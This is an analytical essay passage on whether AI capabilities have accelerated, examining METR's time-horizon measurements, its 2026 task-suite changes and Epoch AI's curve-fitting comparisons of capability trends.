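METR measures difficulty in human working time, so its results seem to be independent support for the acceleration. For each task, it estimates how long a skilled person needs. It then runs an AI model on all the tasks several times and fits the probability of success as

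$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log h - \log t)}}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's 50 percent time horizon, and $\beta$ determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each AI model has a single $\beta$ for the whole suite. A constant doubling time appears as a straight line on a chart of $\log h$.

METR's suite also joins separate sets of tasks end to end. It has 66 very short tasks from SWAA (software atomic actions), 157 longer ones from HCAST, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and security, and 5 machine-learning research tasks from RE-Bench. Lewis points out that the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the plain share of tasks solved, which rises by about 6 percentage points each time the horizon doubles. Plotted against release dates, that share starts to rise faster at around 25 percent. At that point models have solved nearly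 all the SWAA tasks and depend on HCAST for further gains.

There is good reason to expect HCAST to be steeper, because a long task requires many small steps and one failure can spoil the result. If the steps are independent and the model can't repair its mistakes, raising its success rate on each step from 95 to 97.5 percent raises its success rate on a 20-step task from 36 to 60 percent.

An experiment in METR's note on its modelling assumptions (2026) is consistent with this. METR changed the results of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although better results should raise it. Lewis's explanation is that a single curve has to compromise between a shallow slope on SWAA and a steep one on HCAST. Once the failures on short tasks are removed, the curve can become steeper, and it crosses 50 percent earlier. METR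 attributes the result to the logistic curve itself, which allows almost no chance of failure on very easy tasks. Both explanations may be right. The effect was substantial only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the limit of the suite.

METR also found that leaving out the SWAA tasks changes its horizons by less than 10 percent, or less than about a seventh of a doubling. The frontier horizon has doubled several times since GPT-4, so if the change is also that small for the 2023 models, the join with SWAA explains little of the growth since then. It could still affect comparisons with the years before 2023, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could do little except very short tasks.

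Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another bend in the scale by estimating, from 228 tasks and 26 AI models, how difficulty for AI depends on human time. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and elsewhere it rises almost linearly with the logarithm of time. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

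The flat stretch could explain a burst of growth while the frontier crossed it. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 60 minutes in February 2025. But growth didn't fall back to its old pace afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, which implies a doubling about every 3.7 months since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with a long-run average of about 7 months since 2019. The 3.7-month figure is approximate because both Claude horizons have wide margins of error, but the flat stretch alone can't account for the fast growth beyond it.

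### How a new task suite changed the doubling time

METR (2026) replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. The new suite added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 of the rest, raising the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks that take a person at least 8 hours rose from 14 to 31, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 and estimated the others. METR also moved to different testing software, which had a fairly small effect.

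METR ran 14 of its 33 models on the new suite, so the effect of the switch on individual models is visible. The table gives 50 percent horizons in minutes.

| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

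The older models' estimated time horizons fell on the new suite and the newer models' rose, so the measured growth rate increased. GPT-5 is 4.7 doublings above the March 2023 version of GPT-4 on the old suite and 5.9 on the new one. For all models since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the old suite and 131 on the new one. METR describes this as 20 percent faster progress, but a doubling time about 20 percent shorter means 26 percent more doublings a year. For models since 2024, the doubling time is 109 days on the old suite and 89 on the new one.

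Much of the faster estimate reflects the change in tasks, although *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, treated it as news about AI progress, and as the most relevant news in the update for people who follow AI. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties, because it had no rigid rule for choosing them. In an earlier note on the limits of its measure, METR (2026) acknowledged that the range of tasks its suite represents isn't well defined.

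The change of suite also made the acceleration look larger. Horizons have doubled faster since 2024 than over the whole period from 2019, by a factor of 1.8 on the old suite and 2.2 on the new one. METR didn't rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the new long-run trend combines their old estimates with new ones for later models. If those three models' horizons would also have fallen on the new suite, the trend understates early growth and overstates the acceleration.

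The two suites therefore can't count as separate confirmations. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point about METR's published data, in which the old and new releases share 155 tasks and 1,707 runs.

The estimates become much less reliable near the upper limit of the suite. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR added the notice with its result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Two months earlier, METR had corrected a mistake in its fit that had exaggerated growth by lowering the horizons of weak models and raising those of strong ones. The correction reduced recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Opus 4.6's horizon drops from 12 hours to about 7 if METR counts only the private tasks, mostly because the model did very well on the five public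 RE-Bench tasks.

These problems affect the newest models far more than those of 2024. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined the uncertainty in the human times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, even though individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that grows with task difficulty would. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, for example, the long tasks' times would be too short relative to the others, and true growth would be faster than measured. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

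METR extended the suite again on 20 November 2026, in a report whose full title includes the statement that the relevant capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that the update added far longer and more open-ended tasks. The longer range should make the newest models easier to tell apart, but it also means that the scale joins one more set of tasks.

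### Which checks avoid the joins

The most thorough case for a real acceleration is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures, including a single straight line, an exponential, and separate lines for reasoning and other models. It compared the curves by how well each predicted results over the following six months. It also repeated the analysis with values interpolated for every day, because frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is.

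Progress sped up on three of the four measures. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions overall. Reasoning models had a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. The measures differ in how much they depend on joining different benchmarks.

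| Measure | Acceleration | Joined from different tests |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes | Yes, dozens of benchmarks placed by one fit |
| Mathematics index | Yes | Yes, several contests and benchmarks placed by one fit |
| METR's time horizons | Yes | Yes, three sets of tasks placed by human working time |
| WeirdML V2 | No | No, one benchmark |

The mathematics index avoids one part of Lewis's objection because its subject stays the same throughout. It also uses results on individual questions, so the analysts could estimate a slope for each one. But it still relies on the logistic curve and changes from older to newer tests. Its only main benchmark from before 2024 is MATH Level 5, which Lewis found has 30 to 40 percent lower discrimination than the others. The bend in the mathematics index looks smaller to Lewis than the bend in the general index, as the objection would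 predict, though Lewis admits that this may be wishful reading.

METR's horizons are partly independent because people's working times, rather than AI scores, determine the difficulty of each task. This avoids the circularity of estimating models and benchmarks together. Unequal slopes within the suite can still distort the horizons, as can a human time scale on which equal steps aren't equal steps in difficulty for AI.

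WeirdML V2 is the only one of the four measures that doesn't join different benchmarks, and the only one on which a single straight line fits best. Lewis's explanation predicts this, but it isn't strong evidence. The benchmark has only about a year of results from before the reasoning models, which makes a bend in the trend hard to detect. It also gives a model just five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on such conditions, so a real acceleration elsewhere could be missing from these results.

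There is independent evidence that something changed in 2024. Over a few months, developers spent more computing power on each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and released the first reasoning models. On Mock AIME, a single test that did not change, o1-mini scored far higher than the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, which came out two months later but without such training. Because both models took the same test, joining different benchmarks cannot explain the gap.

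A comparison of this kind establishes a jump in competition mathematics, but not that progress has been faster every year since. A single large jump can easily look like a permanently steeper slope. *METR Time Horizons* accepts that progress sped up but expects it to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets and can no longer grow so quickly.

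The readers' replies under Lewis's essay don't settle the matter either, because none of them tests the explanation on data. One commenter wrote that nearly everyone who works on these measures agrees with the essay's general argument. Another objected that the Epoch index and METR's horizons express the same progress in different units, so steady growth on one corresponds to exponential growth on the other. That point, which Lewis also makes, doesn't explain why both series bend in 2024.

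One useful test would be to run models from before and after the break on a single benchmark with a very wide range of difficulty and compare their progress question by question. Another would be to refit the index with only the older benchmarks and then with only the newer ones. Ho and colleagues' random removal of benchmarks can't replace these separate fits, because each random selection still contains the same mix of older and newer tests.

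Even if the acceleration is real, it may not extend to all kinds of work. The three measures that sped up consist mainly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning. Newsroom America reports that models also had to design new AI evaluations in METR's November 2026 update, and that METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.
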